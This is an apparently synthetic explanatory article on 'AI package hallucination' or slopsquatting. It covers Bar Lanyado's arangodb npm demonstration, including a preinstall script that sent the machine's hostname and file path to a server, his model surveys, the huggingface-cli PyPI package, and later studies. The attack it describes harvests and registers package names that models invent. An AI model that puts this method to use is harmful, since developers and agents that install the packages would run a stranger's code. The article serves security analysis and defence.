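# Bar Lanyado's demonstrations of AI package hallucination attacks, from ChatGPT's invented packages to huggingface-cli

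## How an invented package name becomes an attack, shown with arangodb in 2023

Package hallucination occurs when an AI language model recommends a software package that does not exist. It became a security concern in June 2023, when the researcher Bar Lanyado showed that an attacker could collect invented names from ChatGPT, publish malicious code under them, and wait for other users to get the same advice. In 2024 Lanyado followed up with a larger survey and an empty package, huggingface-cli, which was downloaded tens of thousands of times. It is less clear how useful the technique is to real attackers.

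### Packages and registries

A developer who needs to read a spreadsheet or connect to a database will usually look for a package, a bundle of reusable code that somebody else has written and put online. The public store that holds a language's packages is called a registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm. To get a package, the developer types "pip install" (for Python) or "npm install" (for JavaScript) followed by its name, and a program on their machine, the package manager, downloads whatever the registry holds under exactly that name. It also downloads any other packages that the first one needs, so a single command can bring in code by many strangers.

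Package names go to whoever registers them first. Churilov (2026) writes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a publisher who holds a name generally keeps it, even if a better-known project outside PyPI uses the same one. PyPI's maintainers remove malware and empty packages that only hold a name, and they block certain names in advance for security reasons. But most names are checked only after publication, if at all. Attackers have long exploited this. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 245,000 malicious packages found in open-source registries in 2023 alone.

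Installing an npm package can run code as well as copy files. A package may include install scripts, which are commands that the package manager runs automatically during installation; npm's documentation lists three kinds, "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall". For years npm ran these scripts by default for every package it fetched, including packages the developer had never heard of. Very few packages need install scripts, as the open-source developer Andrew Nesbitt (2026) complained in *npm's defaults are bad*, and most of those that do are compiling C or C++ code. Two competing package managers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked the scripts by default.

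npm followed with version 12 in July 2026. Since then, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, the install scripts of a project's dependencies run only if the developer has explicitly allowed them. An earlier notice, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), describes the procedure: the developer asks npm which packages have scripts waiting, approves the trusted ones, and npm writes the resulting list into the project's own settings file. None of this existed by default in 2023, and the demonstration below relied on an install script. Python has no general immunity either. Spracklen and colleagues point to earlier research in which the installation of Python packages, like that of JavaScript ones, let an attacker run arbitrary code.

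### Where the invented names come in

A language model that writes code will often tell the user which packages to install. Unless it is connected to a package registry, it does not look these names up. It predicts them as it predicts the rest of its text, so it sometimes suggests a plausible name that no package has. Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, gives the example of a model that is asked to read YAML, a common format for settings files, and suggests "yaml_parser", a Python package that is not on PyPI.

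Researchers have several guesses about why particular names come up. Lanyado thought ChatGPT might be inferring a package name from a GitHub project in its training data, or repeating the name of a package that had since disappeared. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from the same public text.

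Normally the mistake wastes a minute or two. The install command fails because the registry has no such package, and the developer looks for another. Once somebody has registered the name, though, the command succeeds. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, and Spracklen and colleagues make this objection to simple lookups as a defense.

Slopsquatting is registering a package under a name that a model invented, so that people who follow the model's advice install it. It resembles two older attacks. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two keystrokes away from that of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype. In dependency confusion, the attacker takes the name of a company's private package and publishes a package under it on the public registry, hoping the company's package manager will fetch the public copy. The researcher Alex Birsan got into more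 than 35 companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and published the method in 2021. In slopsquatting, the model supplies the name and the developer copies it correctly, so the attacker needs neither a typing error nor a leaked name.

The attack is also cheap to prepare. Uploading a package is free, so the attacker pays only for the model's answers. Churilov put the cost of a sweep the size of his own, nearly 200,000 answers from five models, at about $1,160. The attacker can usually query the same models as the victims. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) adds that an attacker with a particular target could ask about specialist software or hardware the target is likely to use, and collect the invented package names in the answers.

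The term "slopsquatting" came after the attack. Nesbitt recounts that in April 2025 he and Seth Larson were discussing registries' records of failed requests, which show what nonexistent packages people are trying to install and therefore which names would be worth taking. Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* identifies Larson as a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that provides PyPI. By 12 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had quoted Nesbitt's definition on his blog, including its description of slopsquatting as "the AI brother of typosquatting".

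Lanyado had called the technique "AI package hallucination" almost two years earlier. The worry that code-writing models might recommend bad packages dates back to 2021, when OpenAI's Codex was new. Spracklen and colleagues report that the risk assessment of the time rated the danger of malicious or typosquatted suggestions as low and did not explicitly cover packages that didn't exist.

### The arangodb demonstration

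Lanyado worked for Vulcan Cyber when he published the first study, and for Lasso Security when he published the second, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, in March 2024. Both companies sold security products. The 2023 post ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of Vulcan's products, and SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* describes Lasso as a generative AI security startup. Neither company stood to lose from an alarming result, so there is reason to examine what the experiments involved.

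For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023), Lanyado's team acted as an attacker would. They collected popular programming questions from Stack Overflow, kept the ones that asked how to do something, and used ChatGPT's API to ask it several hundred of them. After each answer, they asked for more packages that would do the same job. They then took the package names from the install commands in the replies and checked whether each package existed. Some of the packages, including arangodb, did not exist.

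To use the ArangoDB database from a JavaScript program, a developer needs a client, a package that handles communication with the database. The official client that ArangoDB publishes on npm is called arangojs. Lanyado's team, playing the attacker, asked ChatGPT 3.5 how to integrate with arangodb in Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and told it to give the package as an npm install command. After a second question, ChatGPT recommended installing a package called arangodb, which did not exist on npm at the time. A person in a hurry might well make the same mistake, because arangodb is the name of the product, which was already in the question, and the real package's name is only slightly different.

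The team then wrote a package designed to do no damage and published it on npm as arangodb. Its preinstall script started a small program that sent the team's server the machine's hostname (its name on the network), the package's name, and the full path of the folder containing the package's file. This was enough to prove that a stranger's code had run on a computer and to show roughly where. A criminal could have used the same method to look for passwords or access keys.

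Finally, the team simulated a victim asking ChatGPT, in a separate conversation, how to connect to the database. The model again recommended arangodb, which by then existed. When the simulated user installed the package, the script ran and sent the hostname and file path to the server.

ChatGPT produced a package name that nobody had taken, npm let an outsider publish a package under it, ChatGPT produced the same name for somebody else, and installing the package ran the outsider's code. The June 2023 demonstration showed that all of these steps could work for at least one name.

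The demonstration showed little beyond that. The same team asked the attacker's questions, asked the victim's question and typed the install command, with no outside user involved. They also picked their example from a whole collection of invented names. Lanyado describes the victim's question at one point as the same as the attacker's and at another as similar. The difference matters a little because a real developer would phrase the request in their own words, and a name that comes back only for one exact wording would reach few people.

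Outside experts mostly saw the result as a new route for an old kind of attack. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SC Media that attackers use ChatGPT "as a delivery mechanism", and that compromising software through shared libraries was not new. This seems right, since typosquatters could already use everything that comes after the model's answer, from the open registry to the install script.

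The name arangodb is now taken on npm by a "security holding package", the placeholder that npm puts in place of a package it has taken down. Snyk's *arangodb* page lists only this version, dated 28 October 2024. Socket, a company that monitors packages for security problems, reproduces a notice from npm stating that the earlier package contained malicious code. The notice does not identify the publisher, so it could refer to Lanyado's own test package, which sent data from users' machines to an outside server, or to something that another person uploaded later. Snyk counts four downloads of the placeholder a week and Socket counts two. These figures come from long after ChatGPT 3.5 was current, so they don't show how many people would have been fooled by the name in 2023, but they give no sign that many people are trying to install it now.

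### What a real attack needs

Against a developer who is not part of the experiment, four conditions have to hold together.

The attack works only if the model repeats the invented name, because a name that comes up once and never again is useless to an attacker. Lanyado told SC Media that he found it "very concerning how repetitive its answers are", but a single successful repeat does not show the repetition rate, which is how often a model gives the same invented name when somebody asks it the same question again.

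An attack works only if an outsider can register the invented name, and many invented names can't be registered. Under npm's *New Package Moniker rules*, nobody can publish a new package whose name differs from an existing one only in punctuation, so the existence of react-native rules out react_native. The rule didn't block arangodb, which differs from arangojs in its letters. Some npm names also begin with an organization's prefix, and only that organization can publish under it. Churilov sent outside reviewers the npm and PyPI names that all five of his models had invented. Socket judged six of the 18 npm names unusable for an attack, and PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Lanyado found in his second study that the registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google". Go has no central registry, and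 many of the invented Go addresses fell under accounts or web domains that already had an owner.

The attack works only if someone installs the package. A developer may already know the right name, or may first look at the package's page, where a recent creation date and a lack of downloads or comments ought to raise suspicion. Lanyado recommended these checks in 2023, but warned that a careful attacker can hide malicious code inside a package that really works. There may also be nobody to make the checks when an AI agent runs its own install commands.

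The malicious code also has to run before the registry removes the package. Under npm's old defaults, an install script ran within seconds of installation, so the attacker needed only one victim to install the package before moderators removed it. Where npm now blocks the script, malicious code elsewhere in the package can still run, but only once the developer's program loads it, which gives the registry more time to find it.

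## How often the models invented names: the surveys of 2023 and 2024

The arangodb name was one of many found in the 2023 study. Lanyado chose over 40 subjects, such as parsing, mathematics and web scraping, and took the first 100 Stack Overflow questions on each. After filtering, his team asked ChatGPT 201 questions about Node.js and 227 about Python. ChatGPT named at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of the Node.js questions and more than 80 of the Python questions. In total, the team collected over 50 unpublished names for npm and over 100 for Python.

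That makes 428 questions, and the model answered at least 28% of them with an invented name. But in his 2024 post, Lanyado recalls asking 457 questions and getting an invented name for almost 30% of them. Neither post explains the difference of 29 questions, which is too small to affect the overall finding.

The team's follow-up request for more packages matters more, because they counted invented names in either reply. The percentages therefore describe short conversations where the user asks for alternatives. A developer who installs ChatGPT's first suggestion would see fewer invented names, but the 2023 post doesn't show how many fewer.

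### Four models and 47,803 questions

For the 2024 survey, Lanyado tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral. He covered over 100 subjects and five programming environments: Python, Node.js, Ruby, Go and .NET. He reports a total of 47,803 "how to" questions, but the same post says he started with 2,500 and discarded some, so one of the two numbers must refer to something else.

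Lanyado kept the follow-up request but made it more demanding. According to Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface*, he asked each model for a package and then for 10 more that would solve the same problem.

Lanyado sent the questions through LangChain, a toolkit for building software on top of language models. He kept its default prompt, which tells the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and expected this to make invented names rarer. The prompt was probably LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEMPLATE*, which also describes the AI as "talkative" and generous with specific details, and this description may have encouraged invented names. GPT-3.5's rate fell from almost 30% in the first study to 22.2%, but the prompt's effect can't be isolated because the questions and languages had also changed and Lanyado reports no run without the prompt.

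| Model | Questions that drew an invented name | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14% |
| Coral (Cohere) | 29.1% | 24.2% |

Dark Reading gives an average of 35% across the four models. This is correct but not very informative, because Gemini's rate is much higher than those of the other three, which average about 25%. Dark Reading also gives 22.5% for GPT-3.5, where Lanyado has 22.2%.

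### How much the follow-up request added

The technology news site The Register printed a breakdown of GPT-4's results by language. One row appears to count the questions for which GPT-4's first answer contained an invented name. There were 1,847 of these out of 47,803 questions, or about 4%.

If that reading is right, the follow-up request accounts for most of the headline rate of 24.2%. At that rate, roughly 11,600 questions drew an invented name at some point in the conversation. In about five out of six of those conversations, GPT-4's first answer contained no invented names, and one appeared only when Lanyado asked for 10 more packages. This isn't surprising, because many programming problems have only two or three well-known packages that solve them, and a model that has to list 10 more will run out of real ones.

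Asking for 10 more packages each time helps an attacker collect a long list of invented names, but those names will mostly reach people who also ask for many alternatives. Most people who want to connect to a database probably don't. For a developer who asks once and installs what GPT-4 suggests, 4% is a better guide than 24.2%.

### Names that an outsider could not register

*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives the rate at which GPT-4 hallucinated packages in each language. The rate was lowest for Node.js, at 19.3%, followed by Ruby at 23.5%, Python at 25%, .NET at 28.7% and Go at 30.9%. Go and .NET, which had the highest rates, were also the two languages in which many of the invented names were no use to an attacker.

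In Go, the way packages are named is an obstacle to attackers. As Conrod explains in *Life of a Go module* (2021), a package's name is normally the address where its code is stored. When a developer asks for github.com/foo/bar, Go's tools look on GitHub for a project called "bar" in the account "foo". If GPT-4 invents "bar" but the account "foo" is real, only the owner of that account can create the missing project. An attacker can use the name only if the account is invented too, or if the address starts with a web domain that nobody has bought.

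*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the Go packages suggested by several code-writing models and found that more than half of the GitHub addresses were invented. The paper calls invented GitHub projects the largest attack vector. They may be the largest by number of invented addresses, but many of those addresses could be under accounts that already belong to somebody else, where an attacker could not create a project.

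.NET, unlike Go, has a central registry, nuget.org, but one of its rules can stop attackers from registering invented names. An organization can apply to reserve a prefix, the beginning of a package name. According to Microsoft's *Package ID prefix reservation*, nuget.org then rejects any new package whose name starts with that prefix, unless it comes from the organization that reserved it. Many of the .NET names that the models invented began with reserved prefixes, including "AWSSDK", which is reserved for Amazon's cloud tools. The rule doesn't protect every name, because most prefixes aren't reserved and an owner can choose to leave a prefix open to everyone.

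GPT-4 invented names for 30.9% of the Go questions, but gave names an attacker could register for only 2.9%. For .NET, the figures were 28.7% and 21.2%. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* presents the 2.9% and 21.2% as shares of the questions that drew an invented name, but in The Register's table they are shares of all the questions. By the table's measure, about 9% of the Go questions that drew an invented name gave the attacker something to register, which made Go close to useless for this attack. For .NET the share was about 74%, so its rule removed only about a quarter of the opportunities.

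Lanyado discusses these limits only for Go and .NET, but npm and PyPI also refuse some names. The Python and Node.js figures therefore probably slightly overstate what an attacker could use.

### Whether the same name comes back

To measure repetition, Lanyado picked 20 questions at random from those whose first answer had contained an invented name. He asked each model each question 100 times and checked whether the same name came back. The repetition rates ran from 13.6% for GPT-3.5 to 24.2% for Coral. He doesn't spell out the calculation, but GPT-4's 19.6% presumably means the same invented name appeared in about one answer in five.

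Twenty questions is a small sample, and GPT-4's figure of 19.6% is less reliable than it looks. In The Register's table, it is the unweighted average of the repetition rates for four of the five languages. A language with few questions therefore counts as much as Python, and a couple of names that recur unusually often could shift the result.

An average also doesn't show whether some invented names return reliably, which is what an attacker most wants to know. At a rate of 20%, every invented name might return one time in five, or a fifth of the names might return every time and the rest never. The second case is much better for the attacker, who can repeat the questions and register only the names that keep coming back.

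Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one 10 more times, using two OpenAI models and two open-source ones. The name came back all 10 times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the remaining 18%.

Some of this regularity may come from the test settings. A model's "temperature" controls how random its answers are, and most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues asked the open-source models for package names at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model answer the same question almost identically each time. If they kept this setting for the repetition test, ordinary users would see less repetition than the researchers did. This might also partly explain why Lanyado's rates were lower.

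Both tests repeated the same question word for word. Lanyado told Dark Reading that changing the wording made little difference, because the same invented names had come up for many different questions on similar subjects. His post gives no figure for this.

Lanyado found 215 invented names that all four models had in common, and the largest overlap between any two models was between Gemini and GPT-3.5. A shared name is more useful to an attacker because a single upload can reach users of several products. But 215 is small compared with the total, since Gemini alone gave an invented name for around 30,000 questions. The 215 may also include Go and .NET names that no outsider could register.

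### Why Spracklen and colleagues found a much lower rate

Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large academic test. They collected popular Stack Overflow questions on 240 topics, and added prompts that a language model had written from the descriptions of the most popular PyPI and npm packages. From these, 16 models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

The packages a piece of code needs are hard to identify from the code alone, because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. The researchers therefore looked for install commands in the answers, then asked each model which packages the code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original problem. They compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

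The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these mentions were invented. There were 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and CodeLlama 7B, a small model from Meta, had the highest, 26.12%. The OpenAI models invented names no less often in install commands than elsewhere. GPT-4's rate was 4.04% in Python install commands and 4.05% in Python overall. Most of the open-source models had lower rates in their Python install commands than overall, including CodeLlama 7B at 16.15%.

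The study also tested one of Lanyado's guesses about the cause, that models were repeating the names of packages that no longer existed. Only 133 of the invented Python names, or 0.17%, belonged to packages deleted from PyPI. Confusion between languages was a bigger factor, as 8.7% of the invented Python names were real packages on npm.

Spracklen and colleagues describe Lanyado's estimate as five times higher than their own, comparing his 24.2% and 22.2% with their 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4. They swap his two figures, which matters little because the figures are so close. The larger problem is that they measured the share of package mentions that were invented, while Lanyado measured the share of questions that drew at least one invented name after a request for 10 more packages.

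For a rough estimate, suppose that each package GPT-4 names has a probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others. The chance of at least one invented name among *n* packages is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 4.05%, a conversation that names seven packages has a 25% chance of containing an invented one, which matches Lanyado's figure for GPT-4 in Python. With 11 packages, the chance is about 37%.

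Invented names are not really independent, since they probably cluster in obscure subjects, and this would lower the estimates. The studies also used different questions and instructions. Still, the follow-up request is enough to explain the whole gap without supposing that either study measured badly. The 4% figure for first answers in The Register's table also supports this explanation.

### The same test on newer models

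Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. For the November 2026 version of his paper, he checked the names against the live registries. He counted a name as nonexistent only if two separate lookups failed to find it on two occasions at least 12 hours apart, and he allowed for packages published after the model answered.

The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. For DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with publicly available weights, it was 4.8%, far below the 21.7% average for the open-source models of 2024. Most of those models were much smaller, though, and Churilov warns that small models still in use may invent packages as often as before.

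He also counted the share of answers that contained an invented name, which was lower still, at 2.2% to 3.4%. Many answers mentioned no package, and GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The low share supports the explanation that asking for 10 more packages can produce rates as high as Lanyado's, since counting by answer does not in itself produce a high rate.

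Churilov concludes that the newer models match the best commercial models of 2024, but the results differ by language. In JavaScript, the five models invented 1.7% to 2.9% of the packages they named, compared with 4.0% to 8.7% for the OpenAI models in the earlier study. In Python, they invented 4.4% to 6.0%, compared with 3.6% to 5.8% earlier, so there is no sign of progress. The comparison is inexact because Churilov took names from install commands and code rather than asking the models for lists. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, and if the newer models saw them in training, their true rates could be higher.

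Names that several models invent are perhaps the most useful result for an attacker. In the 2024 test, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in his data, but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Each model answered each prompt only once, so much of this repetition must come from different questions or different models, which is the pattern Lanyado had described to Dark Reading.

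More than half of the 104 names are also one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker could have guessed many of these without a model by listing likely misspellings, as typosquatters already do.

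## The empty huggingface-cli package and its downloads

Neither survey involved anyone outside the research, so the results couldn't show whether people would install an invented package. To find out, Lanyado uploaded a package to PyPI as huggingface-cli, a name the models he tested had repeatedly recommended, and left it there for three months.

### Why the name looked right

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its Python package, huggingface_hub, lets programs download files from the site and includes a command-line tool for doing the same. In 2023, users ran this tool by typing huggingface-cli, but they installed it under a different name. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide gave the install command as pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]", where the part in square brackets adds optional extras.

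The models instead recommended pip install huggingface-cli, but PyPI had no package of that name. The mistake was small, since a tool called huggingface-cli existed and came from PyPI, but in a package with a different name.

### The upload and the control package

Lanyado's huggingface-cli package did nothing. In April 2024, its PyPI page showed version 0.1, a 745-byte source archive and no description beyond "HuggingFace integration".

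He also uploaded a control package, blabladsa123, to estimate how many downloads came from scanners, programs that automatically fetch packages and check them for malware. Nobody had any reason to type that name. Its PyPI page has the same version number and summary as huggingface-cli's, and its archive is 743 bytes, so the two packages were almost identical apart from their names.

In his post of 28 March 2024, Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. He did not give the control package's download count or explain how he used that package to decide which downloads were authentic.

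Other accounts give different totals. Dark Reading reports more than 32,000 downloads, which could be a later count, since the total was still rising when Lanyado published. It also says Lanyado uploaded the package to Hugging Face's own repository of AI models, but he actually uploaded it to PyPI.

The Register's figure is harder to reconcile with Lanyado's. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, which summarizes The Register's story, the package had more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, half of the 30,000 Lanyado reported for roughly the same period. The Register and Lanyado both described their figures as authentic, so the difference does not seem to come from subtracting scanner downloads from a raw count of 30,000.

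The disagreement about the upload date is probably less serious. Willison put the upload in January 2024, while The Register's account puts it in December 2023. Three months before Lanyado's post would be the end of December, but Willison was writing on 1 April and may have counted back three months from then.

### What PyPI counts as a download

PyPI does not display download counts, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them highly inaccurate. Pip, Python's package manager, keeps copies of the files it downloads, so reinstalling a package on the same machine may not add to the count. Mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that other organizations run, can also distort the count. Copying a package to a mirror adds a download, but PyPI doesn't count installations from the mirror.

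One machine can also add many downloads. In June 2023, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,814 PyPI packages 100 times, bypassing pip's cache, as they describe in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). By the end, the median package in this group had 83 more downloads than the median package they had left alone. They had excluded known mirroring programs from the data, but the scripted downloads still passed as human ones. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy et al., 2025) found no evidence that registries limit repeat counting, for instance to one download per address per day.

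Repeat downloads can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Many software teams automatically rebuild and test their program after every change, often on a fresh machine that has to download everything again. If one busy project had `pip install huggingface-cli` in its build script, it could add dozens of downloads a day. Shen and Sood warn that their filtered figures may include downloads from automated builds like these.

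Even a package that nobody uses will collect some downloads, because mirrors and bots regularly fetch every package. For this reason, *SpellBound* (2020), a study of typosquatting on npm and PyPI, took 350 downloads a week as the minimum for a popular package and noted that a package below this level might have no real users. As a rough guide to automated downloads, that rate comes to about 4,550 over 13 weeks. The Register's figure for huggingface-cli is more than three times that, and Lanyado's is between six and seven times. Mirrors and bots therefore probably don't explain the whole count, although there may have been many more of them in 2024 than in 2020.

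PyPI's public download logs make a better estimate possible. A project called Linehaul sends them to BigQuery, Google's database service, and each entry records the file, the time and the program that downloaded it. In the Python Packaging User Guide's example, pytest, a popular testing package, had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, 24.3 million of them (93%) through pip. For an obscure new package, the share from mirrors could be much larger.

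Daniel Hnyk used these logs to measure a real attack, counting 46,996 downloads of two compromised releases of the LiteLLM package in the 46 minutes they were available (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). A similar search for huggingface-cli and blabladsa123 should show whether 15,000 or 30,000 is closer to the truth. Neither Lanyado nor the press coverage breaks the downloads down by installing program.

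### What one control package can subtract

Subtracting the control's downloads removes the ones that any new package would get from mirrors that copy all of PyPI and scanners that check every upload. The rest are due to the name huggingface-cli. They include downloads by people following AI advice, but also by people who guessed the name and by build systems that ran the same command repeatedly.

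Scanners run by security companies that look for impostors may have downloaded huggingface-cli more often than the control package, blabladsa123, because a new package with Hugging Face's name on it would interest those companies more. If so, the control understates how much of huggingface-cli's traffic was automated.

Lanyado also had only one control, so it is impossible to tell how much background downloads vary between meaningless names. He could have uploaded ten for free, but even ten would not have isolated the effect of AI. To do that, he needed controls with names that a person might plausibly guess but that the models did not recommend. If those had drawn few downloads and huggingface-cli had drawn thousands, AI advice would be the obvious explanation.

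### Did the downloads come from AI advice?

Some of the downloads probably came from people following a model's advice. The models were giving out the command to install huggingface-cli, and many developers were using them by early 2024. But Lanyado doesn't report how often the models repeated this name, and a download log can't show where somebody found the command they typed. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own errors.

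The name is easy to guess. Somebody who has seen a colleague run huggingface-cli and wants the same tool will naturally try pip install huggingface-cli. Researchers knew about this sort of confusion before ChatGPT existed. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021), a study of security threats to Python users, lists aws-cli and awscli, the actual package for Amazon's command-line tool, as a pair of names that an attacker could exploit.

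Willison made a mistake while correcting the models. He wrote that the right package was "huggingface[cli]", which would make pip install a package named huggingface, not huggingface_hub. The huggingface package on PyPI has a single version, more than five years old. code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page, part of a French government catalog of open-source software, lists 110,952 downloads for it in one month, over three times as many as Lanyado reported for his package in three months. The count is undated. Six other packages depend on huggingface, so part of the traffic must be automatic, and AI advice could also be contributing. Still, an abandoned package can evidently get a lot of downloads if its name is obvious enough, so 30,000 downloads are not in themselves a sign that AI was involved.

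The number of people using Hugging Face's software also makes 30,000 downloads less surprising. The real library, huggingface_hub, had about 47 million downloads in a month, according to code.gouv.fr, apparently in mid-2024. Lanyado's package had about 10,000 a month, or one for every 4,700 of the real library's. Most of the 47 million were probably automatic, because other packages install huggingface_hub as a dependency. The proportion of people who typed the wrong name would therefore be higher than one in 4,700, though it could still be quite small.

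Mac users had another reason to expect a package with this name. Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, had a genuine one, which installed the tool with `brew install huggingface-cli`. Someone who had used that command on a laptop might well try the pip equivalent on a server. Homebrew's page for the package shows 25,365 installations in the year to June 2025, but it does not show when Homebrew added the package, which may have been too late to explain the downloads in early 2024.

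It would help to know whether people were writing pip install huggingface-cli before Lanyado's upload. No example from before December 2023 has surfaced, but this is weak evidence that people weren't making the mistake. The command failed until then, so anyone who tested their instructions before publishing them would have corrected it. Even an example from 2023 wouldn't prove that a person made the mistake independently, because ChatGPT was already available and the writer might have copied the command from it.

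Human and AI errors are also difficult to separate because models may learn wrong names from tutorials, as Churilov suggests. A model that recommends huggingface-cli would then be reproducing a confusion that people already had. Both people and models would have made the mistake more often because the tool and its package had different names.

### The Alibaba and Hugging Face repositories

Lanyado searched GitHub for the package's name and found that several large companies used or recommended it in their repositories. In his post, he gives the example of the README, or introductory instructions, of a repository for research by Alibaba.

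The repository was GraphTranslator, the code for a 2024 research paper about making data on networks usable by a language model. To run it, users must download a dataset and several model files from Hugging Face, so its authors had an ordinary reason to mention the command-line tool. They told readers to install huggingface-cli and later removed the line. A June 2026 copy of the README on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, gives instructions for fetching the files with git, a standard tool for copying code, and does not mention huggingface-cli.

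The case shows that a research group at Alibaba was sending its readers to a package that a stranger controlled. Those readers, probably mostly other researchers, were the people at risk. There is no evidence that an AI model wrote the line that sent them there, or that Alibaba's own systems ever installed the package.

Some reporting claimed much more than this. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* has a headline about hackers and enterprise repositories, but the article describes only how an attack could happen. The package it discusses was harmless, and Lanyado had uploaded it himself.

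Hugging Face made the same mistake. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports that one of the company's own projects used the package, and that the company removed it after Lanyado got in touch. If the tool's own developers could get the package name wrong, outsiders could too, without help from a model. This case is also more worrying for security, because an attacker who had taken the name first could have run code on any computer that installed the package as part of that project, whether a person or a model had made the original mistake.

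Lanyado's upload may have helped the wrong install command to spread, because the command no longer failed. The empty package did not contain the tool, but many users would already have had it. The tool comes with huggingface_hub, and code.gouv.fr counts 665 packages that depend on that library. A developer who had installed one of them could install Lanyado's package, type huggingface-cli and see the real tool start. They would have had no reason to suspect that the install command was wrong, and might well have copied it into a README or a build script. Some of the downloads Lanyado counted could have come about this way.

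### The tool's new name

In October 2025, Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) announced that hf, a redesigned version of the tool, would replace huggingface-cli. Hugging Face now tells pip users to install huggingface_hub, without the part in square brackets, and Homebrew users to run brew install hf.

The company also publishes the tool on PyPI as hf. Another package previously had that name and has moved to hfdol. A person or model that uses the command as the package name will now get the right package.

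The old name will take longer to disappear, because tutorials written before the change still use the huggingface-cli command, and models may keep learning it from them. Hugging Face could have avoided most of the trouble in 2023 by registering huggingface-cli on PyPI itself and making it install the real tool.

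## Whether attackers have used invented names

In March 2024, Lanyado told The Register that, apart from his own harmless package, he had "yet to identify an exploit of this attack technique by malicious actors". He added that such an attack would be hard to identify because it leaves few traces.

Lanyado was right about the traces. When a registry removes a malicious package, its records show the name, the publishing account and the code, but not why the publisher chose that name or why anyone installed the package. An attacker who got a name from ChatGPT would leave the same records as one who thought of it unaided. To tell them apart, somebody has to show that models were generating the name before the attacker registered it. Even then, the victims may have found the name somewhere else.

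Since 2024, researchers have registered invented names, and criminals have published hundreds of malicious packages under names that a model might suggest. There is much less evidence of malware published under a name that models are known to have invented first. The best example is a single package in Churilov's study.

### How many invented names get registered

Churilov collected 2,282 invented names from his five models in April 2026. When he checked in November, 25 of them, or about 1%, had since appeared on PyPI or npm.

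He did not inspect the contents of 22 of these packages. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one of them described it as a name reservation. The last was an npm package that had contained malware, which npm had already replaced with a placeholder. A model generated the name before somebody published the malware under it, as would happen in slopsquatting, but this doesn't prove that the attacker got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package because a model suggested it.

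The 22 uninspected packages could be malware, researchers' placeholders or ordinary software. Invented names sound like real ones, so developers will sometimes choose them for real projects. Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models did not suggest, and neither did Lanyado with huggingface-cli.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket his list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day he accidentally put the list in a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, and wrote down his method before checking the registries.

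The main test compared published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and how often they came up. None of the 87 published names had been taken, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. Across the whole dataset, about 1% of the names in each group had been taken (one of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones).

Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the groups were small. Churilov calculates that the study could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. His 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but one registration among the 87 would have raised that limit to about 4.5 points. Few people may have seen the list. An archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository. Attackers who can cheaply produce a similar list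 also have little need for Churilov's.

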